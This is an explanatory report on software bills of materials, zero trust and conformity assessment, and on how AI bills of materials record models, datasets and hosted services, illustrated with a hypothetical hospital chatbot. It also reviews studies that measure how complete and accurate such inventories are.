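# Software bills of materials, zero trust architecture and conformity assessment as tools for AI system assurance

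## What are the three tools, and what does each show about ordinary software?

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets a stated claim about it. The claim has to come first, and it has to be specific enough to check. "This program is secure" is too vague to gather evidence on, but a buyer can check, or pay somebody else to check, that a program contains no library with a publicly known flaw or that it logs every change to an appointment. Confidence is then justified only in that claim, and only to the extent that the evidence supports it. Software bills of materials, zero trust architecture and conformity assessment support quite different claims.

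All three tools help organisations that depend on software they did not write. For example, a hospital might buy a scheduling program that staff use to book clinics and operating theatres. The program runs on a server in the hospital's own data centre and reads from the staff roster and the patient database. The vendor wrote some of the code and took the rest from elsewhere, much of it from free libraries that thousands of other programs also use. A software bill of materials lists what is in the program. Zero trust limits what the program can reach while it runs. Conformity assessment produces evidence on whether the program or its vendor meets written requirements.

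### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, origins and dependencies. The list is nested because a component usually has components of its own. Hospitals care about these lists because a flaw in any one component can expose the whole program and the network around it, as Scott Gee of the American Hospital Association explained in a notice (AHA, 2025).

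The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a popular logging library. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Many of the people running those projects had never chosen the library, which came with other software they had chosen.

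Suppose the scheduling program was one of them. Without an SBOM, the hospital has to ask the vendor whether the program contains the library, and the vendor may have to ask its own suppliers. With one, the security team can search the SBOMs of every program it runs for the library's name and the affected versions given in the public warning. A match shows which program contains the library and through which chain of dependencies. The search is a database query, so it can take minutes if the hospital already has an up-to-date SBOM for each program and a tool that can read them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) says only that the response is significantly faster and gives no figure.

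The hospital may be safe despite a match, because the program can include the library without ever calling the faulty part. Vendors can publish a separate advisory stating whether the flaw affects their product, which spares customers a good deal of unnecessary emergency work.

An SBOM must be more complete to rule out a flaw than to reveal one. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not name the flawed component, but an omitted component could make that conclusion wrong. By CISA's account, the 2021 version of the minimum elements covered only top-level dependencies, so a list could have met that standard and still left out a logging library three layers down. The 2026 version calls for every component, at any depth. Where information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they do not know it or are withholding it.

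The current minimum for a software bill of materials has 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021. Nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when, with which tool and at what stage of building the software. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence and dependencies, the identifiers that let a tool look it up in a database of known flaws, and a hash and the algorithm that produced it.

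A hash is a short value computed from a file that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The hospital can compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the one on the list. If they match, it has the file that the list describes. The vendor can also add a digital signature to the whole list, using a key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since. Neither technique shows whether the list is accurate. A vendor can sign a list that omits half the components, and the signature will still be valid. CISA's minimum elements do not cover the accuracy and completeness of the data, but CISA points buyers to tools that analyse the finished program for components missing from the list.

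The idea comes from manufacturing, and hospitals took it up early. Zhang and colleagues trace it to itemised weapons drawings in the First World War. They date SPDX, the first of the two main software formats, to 2011, when developers wanted to keep track of licences. They date the other, CycloneDX, to 2018, by which time the worry was security. Medical device makers and hospitals then led a trial of whether the makers could produce SBOMs and the hospitals could use them to manage risk. *Software Component Transparency* (2019), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, describes the trial. In May 2021 a presidential order on cybersecurity, Executive Order 14028, required the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. Aske (2021), the chief information security officer of NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital,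 was among those who wrote in, and the hospital had long argued for SBOMs in health care.

NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) followed on July 12. CISA published a revised draft in August 2025 and the final version on July 29, 2026, with 18 agencies from 14 countries as authors, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Agreement on that scale is useful mainly because a vendor that sells in many countries can prepare one list for all of them. The 2026 version creates no legal duties. It covers AI software but adds no fields for it, and refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 countries' agencies published in May 2026. The 2021 text warned that an SBOM ["will not solve all software security problems"](#) and serves as a base for other tools, and that still holds.

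### Zero trust

Suppose the hospital has the flawed library, and an attacker takes over the scheduling server before anyone installs the fix. The damage depends on what the rest of the network will accept from that server.

In the older design, a firewall separates the hospital's internal network from the internet, and machines inside the firewall largely trust one another. The attacker now controls one of those machines and may easily reach the pharmacy system or the patient records from there. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes it as one of the biggest challenges US federal agencies have faced. That guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is widely known by its number, SP 800-207. The boundary has also become hard to locate. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and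 colleagues, 2026) points to company data that sits in the cloud and employees who reach it from home or a coffee shop on their own devices.

Zero trust is a security design that trusts no request on the basis of where it comes from and checks each one against policy. It assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. In the NIST model, a subject (a person, program or device) requests access to a resource, such as a database, a printer or computing time. Between the two, a policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision.

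At seven in the morning, the hospital's scheduling program requests the list of surgeons on duty from the roster database. The request reaches the enforcement point, a gateway directly in front of the database, which forwards it to the decision point. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision. The engine checks the program's identity and the hospital's rules for that database. It can also take into account the server's patches and known vulnerabilities, the time of day, the program's past behaviour and attacks reported by other organisations. If the engine approves the request, the administrator issues a credential for this session and has the gateway open a connection. The gateway closes the connection when the work is done, or earlier if something suspicious turns up.

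Approval covers one session with one resource, so a program allowed to read the roster must still pass the pharmacy system's own check before using that system. The program also gets only the access its present task needs, a rule known as least privilege, so it may be able to read the roster but not edit it. Rose and colleagues accept that the check on a requester may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the session, which is looser than the movement's slogan, "never trust, always verify", suggests.

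Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the departure area. The checkpoint has no control over what happens beyond it, so the larger the area behind it, the more has to be trusted without further checks. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close to each resource as possible, as if every boarding gate had its own security line. For software, this adds some delay and requires a great deal of configuration, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of the old design and the new.

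Zero trust limits the damage an attacker can do to the hospital. An attacker who controls the scheduling server can do whatever the scheduling program could do, but should find it much harder to do anything else. NIST lists stolen credentials and attacks on the decision point as remaining threats. The checks also cover only access. If the program has permission to write to the appointment book and a bug makes it book two operations into the same theatre at the same time, both requests will pass.

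### Conformity assessment

Requirements can cover that sort of bug. For example, the hospital's contract might state that the program must never double-book a theatre and must record who changed each appointment. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, management system or body meets specified requirements. The vocabulary comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a specified requirement very broadly, as any "need or expectation that is stated". An assessment that finds the program doesn't meet its requirements is still a conformity assessment.

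Assessments are classified by who does them. If the vendor tests its own program, that is first-party assessment. If the hospital sends in its own people, or a group of hospitals does so jointly, that is second-party assessment, because they have an interest as users. A third-party assessor is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the product as a user. Under ISO's definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party assessment.

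The assessor first selects what to examine, for instance release 4.2 of the program and a sample of the functions that change appointments. The next step, which the standard calls determination, can be testing, inspection or an audit of records. For the hospital, a tester might try several hundred conflicting bookings to see whether any get through. A reviewer then checks whether the selection and the tests were adequate for the requirement, and a decision follows on whether the evidence demonstrates that the program meets it. If it does, the assessor issues a statement saying so, a step called attestation. Surveillance repeats some or all of the work at intervals, so that the statement stays valid as the vendor ships new versions.

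An attestation is called a declaration when the vendor makes it and a certification when an independent body does. People often confuse certification with accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the certifiers and laboratories themselves. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* reproduces the standard's definition, under which accreditation formally demonstrates a body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation for particular assessment tasks. A testing laboratory is therefore accredited, while the scheduling program receives a certificate if it passes.

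A supplier's declaration of conformity costs less than third-party certification and is often enough. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), NIST's introduction to the subject, recommends a declaration where failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist for selling products that don't meet the requirements, or where such products can be removed from the market. Third-party certification suits cases with greater risks, because the certifier should be free of commercial pressure to approve the product. Some laws require it, including the EU AI Act for certain AI systems.

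A certificate's value to the hospital depends on what the certifier examined and what the requirements covered, neither of which is visible on the certificate's face. A product certificate concerns the program, while a management system certificate concerns how the vendor runs its business, such as how it handles security incidents or trains its staff. A vendor with excellent procedures can still ship a bad release. To show why the requirements matter, Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element will not ensure electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. They also prefer standards that specify how a product must perform over standards that prescribe its design. For a water pipe, the standard should specify the pressure it must withstand and let the maker choose copper or steel.

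Performance requirements of that kind need a test that people trust. Such a test exists for a pipe, and more or less exists for a double-booking rule, since a tester can try the awkward cases and a programmer can read the code that enforces the rule.

### When the behaviour comes from data

Suppose the vendor's next release includes a machine-learning model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books those slots.

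A model of this kind is a long calculation that combines facts about a patient with a large number of stored values, called weights, to produce a probability. The weights determine the model's behaviour. A small model may have a few thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. In training, a program sets the weights by running the model on past examples, measuring how far its predictions were from what happened, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. For example, the vendor might train a general model on records from many hospitals and then fine-tune it on this hospital's own. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, sometimes in cases that the new data did not include.

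Suppose patients from one district missed more appointments in the past because the bus service was poor. The model learns this pattern and double-books them more often, so they wait longer than everyone else, even now that the buses run on time. The SBOM can correctly list the model file, its version and its hash without revealing the problem. Looking up a library works because a given version has the same flaw wherever it runs, and whoever found the flaw can usually identify the code responsible. Here the code is fine, and no single weight is the mistake. Zero trust will not catch the problem either, because the program is allowed to write to the appointment book and each booking is a legitimate request. The problem can also occur when the vendor holds a certificate for its development procedures and has followed all of them.

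Ordinary software surprises its makers too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a programmer who suspects an unfair rule in ordinary code can look for it. Nobody can tell how a model will behave from its parts list, its permissions or its maker's procedures, and inspecting the weights is not yet a dependable way to find out. To learn how the model treats patients from that district, somebody has to run it on cases like theirs, then judge how far the results apply to untested patients and to the next version of the weights.

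## What should a bill of materials for an AI system list?

Suppose the scheduling vendor also sells the hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments. The vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on past conversations between patients and booking staff. When a patient asks a question, the program searches a retrieval database of hospital leaflets and clinic pages and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. If the question is in a language the model handles badly, the program uses an API, an interface for sending requests between programs, to send it to a larger model that another company runs on its own servers.

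An ordinary SBOM for the chatbot would list the libraries in the chat program and might list nothing else. CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, and weights, conversations and leaflets are all data. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends an SBOM to cover models, datasets and how they were made.

### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries, working with the European Commission, agreed on 50 elements in seven clusters, in addition to the fields of an ordinary SBOM. The elements are voluntary, and the group left others to work out the technical details of recording them.

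The metadata cluster has ten elements and describes the list itself. Nine match CISA's fields for an ordinary SBOM, such as the author, the date and the tool. The tenth covers relationships between components, including cases where one is largely derived from another. A reader can use this cluster to judge whether the list is current. If the chatbot was updated after the list was, the hospital should ask for a new one.

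Nine elements describe the system as a whole: its name, version, producer, components, last update and intended use, the kinds of input and output it handles, how data moves between its parts, and what happens to users' data. The entries on data are probably the most useful to a hospital. They should show a privacy officer that some patients' questions are sent outside the hospital, who receives them, and whether the recipient uses them to improve its own models. The group accepts a link to technical documentation for some of this information, so the officer may have to read that documentation to find the answer.

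The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements for each model. Seven identify the model: name, identifier, version, date, producer, hash and hash algorithm. If somebody reports a flaw in a model, a security team can search its AIBOMs for the identifier, much as it would search for a software library. Lawyers can check the licence entry, which can also show whether the maker released only the weights or the training data too. Other elements cover the model's architecture, size, accepted input and training, and provide links to further documents.

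The model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from, belongs in a general description along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. An author who wants lineage to be searchable should also record it as a relationship, because a tool cannot reliably search free text for every model derived from a given base.

Each dataset entry has ten elements: name, identifier, hash, licence, purpose, content, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, and the tools and other datasets used to make it. Provenance records where a component came from and what was done to it, which for a dataset includes how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. The hospital could learn from these entries that the vendor trained the chatbot on medical details, and ask what permission the vendor had to use them. The bill also lists test datasets, so a reader can check whether the vendor tested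 the model on its training data. For the no-show model, the statistics could show that patients in one district missed far more appointments than those in others, but only if the vendor chose to break the figures down by district.

The two infrastructure elements are a list of the software needed to run the system and a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists. They help when a flaw is in a machine-learning framework or a processor's firmware.

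The security cluster has four elements: the protections in place, the standards the producer follows and the certificates it holds, a link to its security contact details, and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities. The vendor might list a filter against prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions from someone other than its user. The hospital would then know the filter exists and could ask for test results.

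Only two elements concern performance, one for security measures such as resistance to manipulation and the other for operational figures such as uptime and response time. Neither covers accuracy, so a chatbot that gives patients the wrong appointment times could still have excellent figures here, although an honest vendor would mention the problem under the model's known limitations. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives a model before each conversation, also has no dedicated element. Changing those instructions can change the chatbot's behaviour considerably without changing the hash of the weights.

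### How SPDX and CycloneDX record a model

Vendors normally use SPDX or CycloneDX to record these elements in a machine-readable file. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added support for models and datasets in version 1.5, in June 2023. SPDX followed in April 2024 with version 3.0, which has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI models and for datasets.

In SPDX, a model is an "AI package". A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group, for a model that classifies the sentiment of a text, lists the model's name, version and download address, a training setting (100 passes through the data), an accuracy score and the electricity the model uses when it runs. A dataset has its own package, with fields such as size, collection, known biases and anonymisation.

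Each link between packages is a separate record that names two items and the type of relationship between them. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the types, which are named so that each link reads roughly as a sentence. The vendor would record that the fine-tuned model is "trainedOn" the support conversations and a "descendantOf" the base model. The model reads passages from the retrieval database while answering but never trained on them, so "hasDataFile" fits that link, since its definition covers databases. That type does not imply that the chatbot needs the database to work, so the vendor should also add a "dependsOn" link.

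CycloneDX records a model's ancestry in the model's entry. The example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* is a text-to-speech model built on an earlier model that predicts speech sounds. The earlier model appears as an ancestor in a section called "pedigree", with links to its documentation and to a record of how its maker built it. The text-to-speech model's entry also points to the training dataset, which is listed elsewhere in the file. According to HexDocs' *API Reference*, which documents a software library for the format, pedigree can also record variants whose exact relationship to the model is unknown. This is useful for open-weight models, which people copy, alter and republish.

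With either format, the hospital could find out which of its systems descend from a given base model, as long as every vendor filled in the link and identified the base the same way. The link does not show how one model was derived from the other, so the vendor has to explain the method elsewhere in the record. A flaw in the base may carry over differently depending on the method, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, whereas distillation trains a model on another model's outputs.

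### Model cards

Many models already come with a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, test results, limitations and biases. Zhang and colleagues date both model cards and datasheets, the equivalent for datasets, to 2018. A card helps a person decide whether a model suits a job, while an AIBOM is a file for software to search and covers the whole system. The base model's card might include a warning that its makers tested the model mainly in English, but it could not list the vendor's retrieval database or the version of the chat program's logging library.

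An AIBOM can contain a model card or link to one. According to the specification text reproduced in HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, a CycloneDX BOM should include a model card section for every machine-learning model and must not attach one to anything else. The G7 group treats the card as one of the outside documents an entry can link to.

### How the SPDX extension was designed and tested

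*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers wrote the SPDX profiles. A working group formed in 2021 and held open weekly calls. By May 2024 it had met 82 times with 92 different participants, 20 of whom came to more than six meetings. The members considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. (The paper also counts 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, which add up to 38, and does not explain the difference.) Only 11 fields are compulsory, five for models and six for datasets.

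The group deliberately kept the compulsory part of the bill of materials small. Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, but practitioners objected that most organisations do not keep such records. The group therefore dropped the idea of listing every possible kind of bias and used a single field for biases the producer has already documented.

The first of four tests compared the fields with laws and ethical standards. SPDX had a place for 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the EU AI Act requires providers to register in a public database for certain AI systems. It had no place for who took part in testing. SPDX fully covered the medical device rules, partly because those rules accept free-text summaries that fit into general SPDX fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues also extracted 46 requirements from eight studies of how organisations might use an AIBOM, and found a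 place for all of them. They did the matching themselves. Working group members who had not written the paper, and a separate team convened by CISA, reviewed it and broadly approved, but said they would need more time to check it line by line.

Interviews with ten practitioners gave a more independent check, because none had belonged to the working group and the interviewers did not show them the proposed fields. An executive in healthcare software called tracing where AI systems come from ["a general mystery across the industry"](#). The specification included every field the practitioners wanted except those for configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed. However, the sample was small and recruited through professional contacts, and the interviews ended in 2023, before much of today's AI software existed.

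The fourth test took place at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. Staff found that an AIBOM could supply every answer on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, they could fill in 40% of the AIBOM fields automatically from websites and APIs, but someone would have to find the rest by hand or ask for it.

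The tests are good evidence that SPDX has fields for most of what people want to know about a conventional model, but weaker evidence that it does for the hospital's chatbot. Rajbahadur and colleagues themselves say that the specification urgently needs to grow to cover software built on large general-purpose models, with their prompts, agents, retrieval sources and safety filters. SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January 2026, and ISO lists version 3.0 as a draft international standard. The next section covers how often producers fill in the fields.

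### A record for the chatbot

The table shows part of an AIBOM that the vendor might give the hospital. The product and the entries are invented. The vendor marks any missing information as "unknown" or "withheld", as CISA asks for in ordinary SBOMs.

| Part | Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Name and version | Clinic chatbot 2.3 | Known |
| Whole system | Data flow | Most questions stay on the hospital's server; those in 14 languages go to the hosted model | Known |
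| Whole system | System prompt | Vendor regards it as a trade secret | Withheld |
| Base model | Name, version, licence | Open-weight model 1.1; licence allows commercial use | Known |
| Base model | Training data | Maker has published only a general description | Unknown |
| Fine-tuned model | Derived from | Base model 1.1 | Known |
| Fine-tuned model | Hash of weights | Computed from the released file | Known |
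| Fine-tuned model | Training settings | Vendor regards them as a trade secret | Withheld |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Content and sensitivity | 40,000 support conversations, some with health details | Known |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Hospitals that supplied it | Contracts forbid naming them | Withheld |
| Retrieval database | Content | 600 leaflets and clinic pages | Known |
| Retrieval database | Hash | Computed from the copy of December 1, 2026 | Known |
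| Hosted model | Provider, address, model name | As given in the provider's contract | Known |
| Hosted model | Exact version and hash of weights | Provider does not disclose them | Unknown |
| Hosted model | Training data | Provider does not disclose it | Unknown |
| Hosted model | Use of patients' questions | Contract forbids training on them | Known |

If a researcher reports a flaw in version 1.1 of the base model, the hospital can find out in minutes that its chatbot is derived from that version. But it cannot tell whether the base model was trained on stolen patient records that turn up in a popular web dataset. The bill of materials marks the training data as unknown, which is better than leaving the entry blank, because the hospital might take a blank to mean there was no problem.

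The two labels describe only what the author of the list knows. The company that hosts the larger model knows exactly which weights it is running but withholds the information, so the vendor lists the entry as "unknown". The hospital cannot tell from the label whether the vendor asked and got no answer or never asked, so the reasons in the third column are useful.

### Changing datasets and long lineages

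Hospital staff edit the leaflets every week, and each edit changes the retrieval database's hash, so the hash in the table is soon out of date. A web address has the opposite problem, because it stays the same while the content behind it changes. The G7 group lists a version and a date for systems and models, but neither for datasets. SPDX has fields for a dataset's version, its release date and how its owner updates it.

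Training data and retrieval data probably need different treatment. The fine-tuned weights depend on the conversations as they were on the day of training, so the vendor should keep that exact copy and list its hash. For the retrieval database, a dated copy with each release and a log of the edits between releases would let the hospital reconstruct what the chatbot could have retrieved on a particular day. A hash mismatch alone would not help much, because the hash changes whether someone corrects one comma or replaces every leaflet.

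Anyone compiling an AIBOM has to decide how far back to trace a model's lineage. An ordinary SBOM should list every level of dependencies, but a model's ancestry can branch further than a program's, since a base model may have learned from text generated by another model, which had training data of its own. Rajbahadur and colleagues estimate that a full AIBOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. They also point out that ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that much AI research relied on, do not fully disclose their sources, so some lineages will be impossible to complete.

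The G7 group asks for predecessor models and for datasets from which others are largely derived, but doesn't say how far back to go. A workable rule is for each producer to describe its own step and link to the record for the step before, as in the CycloneDX speech example. CISA allows this for ordinary software if the recipient can open all the linked lists. Where no earlier record exists, the producer should mark the preceding step as unknown, because readers could otherwise mistake an incomplete lineage for a complete one.

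### Trade secrets and hosted models

A vendor may have good commercial reasons to keep its training settings or the names of its data suppliers private. CISA asks authors who withhold information to have a process for handling questions about removed security details. It says a buyer may treat the list as incomplete if essential component data is missing, but does not define "essential". The G7 elements also allow vague answers. Under dataset provenance, for example, a vendor could write "commercial agreements" without naming any supplier.

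The vendor can limit what it discloses and to whom. CISA accepts access controls on an SBOM, so the vendor can give the hospital more information than it gives the public. The vendor can also list the hash of a secret dataset without revealing its contents. If a dispute arises later, an auditor with access can use the hash to confirm that the dataset the vendor hands over is the one it listed.

The hosted model is harder to list because its provider can replace the weights without changing the name or address, and the chatbot will keep sending questions as before. CISA wants a new SBOM for every new version of a program, but the vendor cannot issue one for a change it does not know about. Frequent updates are a problem even when the vendor knows about them. CISA warns that sending a new list every time an online service changes could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient, and suggests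 supplying snapshots through an API instead.

The vendor should list the hosted model as a service. CycloneDX entries for outside services give the address, the login requirements, the kinds of data that pass in each direction, and whether the data crosses a trust boundary, such as the edge of the hospital's network. The SPDX services profile in version 3.1 adds availability guarantees, where the provider stores data, and which other companies the provider relies on. The vendor can usually get these facts from a contract. It should also record the date on which it last checked the model's name and version, and ask the provider for a fixed version or for notice of changes. The hospital can learn a good deal from such an entry about where patients' questions go, but very little about the model that answers them. Later sections discuss whether a buyer can verify which model is running.

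### The missing field for autonomy

The hospital might next let the chatbot cancel and rebook appointments on its own. An attacker who took control of it could then do far more damage, even if its models and datasets stayed the same. The G7 group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy. It agreed that this could help people assess the impact of a compromise, especially as AI agents (systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) become more common. But it decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

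That is a reason not to set a common limit on autonomy, but a weaker reason to leave autonomy off the list, since a vendor can report what its chatbot is allowed to do even if people disagree about what it should be allowed to do. For now, a careful reader could find a connection to the appointment book under the system's data flow, but might not learn whether a person approves each change. SPDX may be the first to fill this gap. Rajbahadur and colleagues say its developers are preparing fields for an agent's identity and capabilities, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for AI agents as planned for the second release candidate.

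## How complete are AI inventories in practice, and who requires them?

A format can include a field for training data that nobody fills in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined how much information is available about the models on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models and datasets. They collected 2,942,466 model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, since these were evidently in use. About 84% of the models they kept generate text.

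The researchers made an AIBOM for each model themselves, rather than asking the publishers for one, using a free tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The tool reads a model's public page and files and writes what it finds into a CycloneDX file. The results therefore show roughly what the hospital could learn by running the tool on its chatbot's base model. A publisher with good private records could produce a much fuller list.

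### What the completeness score measures

The tool gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and multiplies the share of fields present in each category by that category's weight. The table shows the average results.

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.00 |
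| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | 6.80 |

The tool then takes off 10% if two or three fields it labels critical are missing, or 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if five or more fields it labels important are missing. The points in the table add up to 57.0, and the penalties bring the mean score down to 54.3.

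All the models got full marks for the required fields, which are the format's name and version and the list's serial number and version number. These fields describe the file the tool creates, so it can fill them in without any information about the model. It can also copy the model's name and web address from Hugging Face. Adding up the lowest result in each category and subtracting 5% gives 46.6, which is also the lowest score any model received. A model whose publisher wrote almost nothing would therefore score about 47, less than eight points below the average.

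The fields that depend on the publisher were filled in much less often. Only 38,542 of the lists (39%) named a dataset, 25% gave training settings, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had anything on safety risks. Nearly every list had a description of the model, so a check for blank descriptions would have passed almost all of them, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every list. The tool probably caused at least some of these gaps, because stating the intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The 19.5% figure may therefore understate what publishers have written, although it is a fair measure of what this tool could retrieve.

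Models with one kind of documentation tend to have others. Of the models that linked to a research paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. But the 269 models with the top score of 68.7 included many compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, so a high score does not mean that the list describes the original model.

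### Tools that disagree about the same software

An AIBOM gets the same completeness score whether it names the right dataset or the wrong one. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the list should contain. For ordinary software, they can often check the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every library the project installs.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared freshly created lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects with the SBOMs that three popular tools produced. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen listed 98.7% of the packages, Syft 43.8% and Trivy 32.7%. On the Rust projects, all three listed at least 83%.

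Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about what belongs on the list. Programmers use some packages only to build or test a program, and customers never receive them. Syft and Trivy leave out many of these packages, which is defensible, but neither does so consistently. Syft omits them for one JavaScript package manager and includes them for two others. Trivy sometimes omits a testing package but lists the packages it depends on. The standards do not specify which kinds of dependency to include, so Prado and colleagues argue that better programming alone would not make the tools agree. None of the three tools recorded a supplier for any package, although the US minimum elements have included that field since 2021.

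Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 projects written in C or C++, Java and Python. On average, two tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the language. A retest a year later with newer versions of the tools showed no significant improvement. Each tool's new lists matched its old ones only about half the time, so a hospital comparing this year's SBOM with last year's could see many differences even if the program had barely changed.

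Some of this disagreement is only about labels. When Wang and colleagues matched packages by name alone, agreement between one pair of tools on C and C++ projects rose from 3% to 76%, though several other pairs stayed below 5%. Wang and colleagues also checked the tools against 100 Python projects whose dependencies they had established independently. The best tool found 58.5% of the known packages and produced a usable list for only 36 of the projects. No tool got more than 20% of the licences right. Yet every tool filled in all the fields that the SBOM formats require, which Wang and colleagues call a ["dangerous illusion of completeness"](#).

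cdxgen found 98.7% of JavaScript packages in one study and 43% of Python packages in the other. Lockfiles probably explain much of the difference. Prado and colleagues ensured that every project had one, while about three quarters of the packages in the Python projects had no stated version. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, so searching them for a flawed library would find no match.

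Such errors carry over into security work. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier test by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. The counts differed partly because the tools used different vulnerability databases. AI systems have all these problems too, because an AIBOM must also cover ordinary libraries and much machine-learning software is written in Python.

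### Are AI inventories accurate?

There is much less evidence on the AI entries. The closest thing to an accuracy test is in *AIGen* (2026), where Pepe, Bifolco and colleagues report a small trial of their own generator. The generator copies settings and results from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields from the project's code and documentation. They added MLflow to eight open-source projects, generated 124 fields and rated each one. They judged 59% to be free of errors, 32% to have only minor omissions and 9% to have large gaps or factual mistakes.

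The entries copied from the log were consistently correct. The mistakes came mainly from the language model, which sometimes invented details, and the section on a model's limitations often needed information that was not in the files. Pepe and colleagues used a small language model. A stronger one would probably summarise the files better, but it could not recover information missing from them.

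A tool that records facts during training should rely less on guesswork. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes one and reports that it adds very little time to training. Its tests covered speed, storage and security, but not whether the entries were correct. To measure accuracy, testers would need models whose training data they already knew. They could then check each generator's list against that data, as Prado and colleagues did with lockfiles.

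### Who pays for a good inventory?

Suppose the hospital asks its chatbot vendor for a complete AIBOM. The vendor has to pay staff to trace old datasets and keep the records up to date. Naming a dataset might also lead to a copyright claim, and disclosing the training settings might help a competitor. But the hospital gets most of the benefit, because it can respond faster when somebody finds a flaw and can avoid products with a doubtful history. A vendor that admits it doesn't know where its data came from may even lose the sale to a rival that doesn't raise the subject.

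The Hugging Face results are consistent with this, since fields that took publishers no effort were full and those that required work or disclosure were mostly empty. But neglect would produce the same pattern, so the study cannot show how much of the gap is due to incentives.

Keeping an inventory helps a vendor manage its own risks and choose its suppliers, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs already, possibly in anticipation of government rules. But a vendor can get these benefits without showing the inventory to any customer.

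The memo discusses two ways to get more vendors to produce AIBOMs. The first follows the US government's work on SBOMs, which Friedman previously led. Vendors, buyers, researchers and agencies would agree on a short list of minimum elements, which would give toolmakers something definite to build. Friedman and Leiserson don't think the G7 list can serve this purpose, because it is voluntary and some of its entries, such as security controls, are too open-ended to record consistently. They would start with facts that are fairly easy to obtain, such as names, versions, licences, hashes and direct suppliers. They would leave a dataset's original sources and processing history for further work, because these are harder to record in a standard way.

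The second route starts with buyers, and a contract or regulation would require vendors to keep an inventory of their models, data and software and to answer questions from it without handing it over. A hospital could then find out whether any product used a particular dataset without learning anything else about the vendor's data. The payment card industry already requires inventories of software components in this way.

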